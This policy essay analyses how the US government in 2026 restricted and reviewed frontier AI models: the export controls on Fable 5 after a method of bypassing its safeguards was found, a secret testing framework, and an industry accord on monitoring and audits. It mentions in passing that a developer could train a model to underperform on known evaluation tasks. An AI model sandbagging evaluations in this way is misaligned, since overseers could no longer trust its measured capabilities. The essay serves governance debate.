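The approval came with conditions. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how it would release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. That gives the department some power to enforce the commitments, but "circumstances" could mean almost anything, and the commitment about future models goes well beyond the fault that started the dispute.

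Anthropic still did not have full freedom over Mythos 5 after the requirement was lifted. According to the company's account, summarised by MLex (2026), officials had cleared the model for American organisations, and Anthropic would coordinate with those officials before offering it to more partners at home and abroad.

Courts could in principle review the controls, but only on narrow grounds. The export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual challenges to agency action, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but Commerce lifted the controls a week after the company sued, so there was little left for a judge to block. Similarly, the reactor tests at Shoreham were over before a court could rule on them.

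### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it would release the model first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards wider release in the coming weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the administration had approved the partners, which implies that officials did more than receive their names.

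A limited first release can make sense when a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, because the people who maintain the software can use the model to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI went along with the request but objected to the process becoming the "long-term default". The objection is strong because an official who approves customers, rather than the model itself, may not have to assess the model at all. Two hospitals with equally good security could also get different answers without learning why.

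The request also gave OpenAI less to challenge in court than Anthropic had, because a company can sue over an order but can't easily sue over a request it chose to accept. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models.

### The framework nobody outside could read

The order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to replace this improvised process with a regular one. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would oversee a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Any model scoring above a threshold would count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which officials would help choose.

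The threshold determines which models the government should examine, but the order contains no test for whether a model is safe enough to release. If the NSA found that a model could break into a power company's network, the model would enter review, but the order does not specify how good its safeguards would have to be for it to leave review. The order also gives officials no power to extend the 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form, but after the events of June, a developer could reasonably doubt how voluntary it was in practice.

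Officials finished the framework on schedule. They told companies about it on 4 August, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) found that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use in testing. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

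By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left developers of open models out of its preview. Large companies could prepare for a test they had heard described, while a small developer had to decide whether to volunteer for one it knew almost nothing about.

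The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

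The White House also wanted to see models before its allies did. In September, Politico reported that officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American testers had finished. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. There is a security reason to fix American systems first, but British testers are one of the few independent sources of evidence about these models, and delaying them makes the public more dependent on a review whose criteria it can't read.

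### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and some reports use only that name, which can make it look like a second agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives both titles for the same document.

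Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

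The Accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for the outside auditor to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". As in any audit of a company against its own plan, the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a monitor designed to catch half of all attempts at misuse would pass if it caught half. The Accord doesn't limit how much danger may remain or specify how confident an auditor must be.

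Even a demanding auditor would struggle to judge how dangerous a model is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it was very hard to make test results informative outside the test settings. Evaluators also have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

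The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding, and the signatories accepted that putting its measures into law might one day make sense. Londono (2026), an analyst at the Cato Institute, raises the possibility in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the Accord, presumably by treating a broken public promise as deceiving customers. That would give the Accord some legal force, but only to hold companies to their promises. Londono also observes that the Accord leaves open when and how the government may intervene. None of its four layers would have settled the dispute over Fable 5.

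| Measure | Published test | Who judges | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June letter | No "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce | Yes |
| 26 June letter | "Appropriate safeguards" | Commerce | Yes, for everyone not exempted |
| 30 June letter | A fresh look at the same risk | Commerce | No, but Commerce may restore the controls |
| GPT-5.6 preview | None | Officials and OpenAI | No |
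| White House framework | None for release | The NSA, on which models to review | No |
| Accord | Controls work "as intended" | The company and its auditor | No |

### Whether the secrecy was justified

The government faced a real danger. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April an earlier version of Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that the fear about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. If Sacks was right about what Amazon's method could do, three weeks of hearings would have left a dangerous tool available to the public. Publishing the evidence immediately would also have shown attackers what to try. The private letter avoided both problems, and the restrictions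 ended in less time than many agencies take to schedule a hearing.

These are good reasons for acting quickly and hiding the method, but much weaker reasons for hiding the standard. An examiner can publish the pass mark without revealing the questions. By August the emergency was over, but the White House still withheld the framework. Some of it may have to stay classified, since a developer that knew the test tasks could train a model to do badly on them. That argument doesn't seem to cover the procedure, the deadlines or the criteria officials use to choose partners.

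Because the government published no test, outsiders cannot tell whether it treated Anthropic fairly, and there were grounds for suspicion. In March, after a failed contract negotiation, the Pentagon had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was suing over it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and he called the order a "standardless export letter". When the June order appeared, Londono had warned that the government's say in choosing partners might be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

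The evidence of a grudge is inconclusive. Amazon's report gave officials an independent reason to act, and two weeks later they held back OpenAI's model too. But OpenAI received a request before its release, whereas Anthropic received an order afterwards. The published record is consistent with both a good reason for the difference, such as a more serious weakness in Fable 5, and a bad one.

Anthropic and Reddie both feared that officials might expect safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can provide. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Since Fable 5 did return, Commerce must have accepted imperfect safeguards, but the next developer still doesn't know what standard they had to meet.

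### What a stated threshold would have changed

The two sides disagreed mainly about facts that someone could have tested. Anthropic claimed that the method of getting round its model's safeguards added nothing to what other public models could do, and Sacks claimed that it unlocked a weapon. Suppose a government laboratory keeps 200 secret hacking tasks that a model's safeguards should block. Commerce announces in advance that it will suspend a model if such a method lets it do more than 20 of the tasks that no other public model can do.

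If Amazon's method had unlocked 12 tasks and GPT-5.5 could already do nine of them, the method would have added three, and Fable 5 would have stayed available. If it had unlocked 60 tasks and GPT-5.5 could already do 15, it would have added 45, and Commerce would have suspended Fable 5. The laboratory could have published those totals without revealing the tasks or the method.

A threshold like this has weaknesses. If Commerce compares each model with the latest ones on sale, five models that each add 20 tasks could together put 100 more within public reach without any of them failing. Commerce would need to fix the comparison at a certain date or also limit the total. Experts would also dispute the choice of 20. In July Anthropic pointed out that the industry had no shared way of judging how serious such a weakness is. It was developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners,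 according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Their expertise would help, but they sell the models or the computing power that runs them, so a public body should choose the limit.

Commerce already has a way to publish criteria for controlling models. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could list those features in a temporary category of the export rules. Every developer could then see which features would subject a model to export controls, although it would still be unclear whether remote access counts as an export.

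The rule would also have to cover what happens during testing. Commerce could suspend a model for three days based on a credible report, and the suspension would then lapse unless the laboratory confirmed the danger. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have either returned on 15 June or stayed suspended for a stated reason, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.
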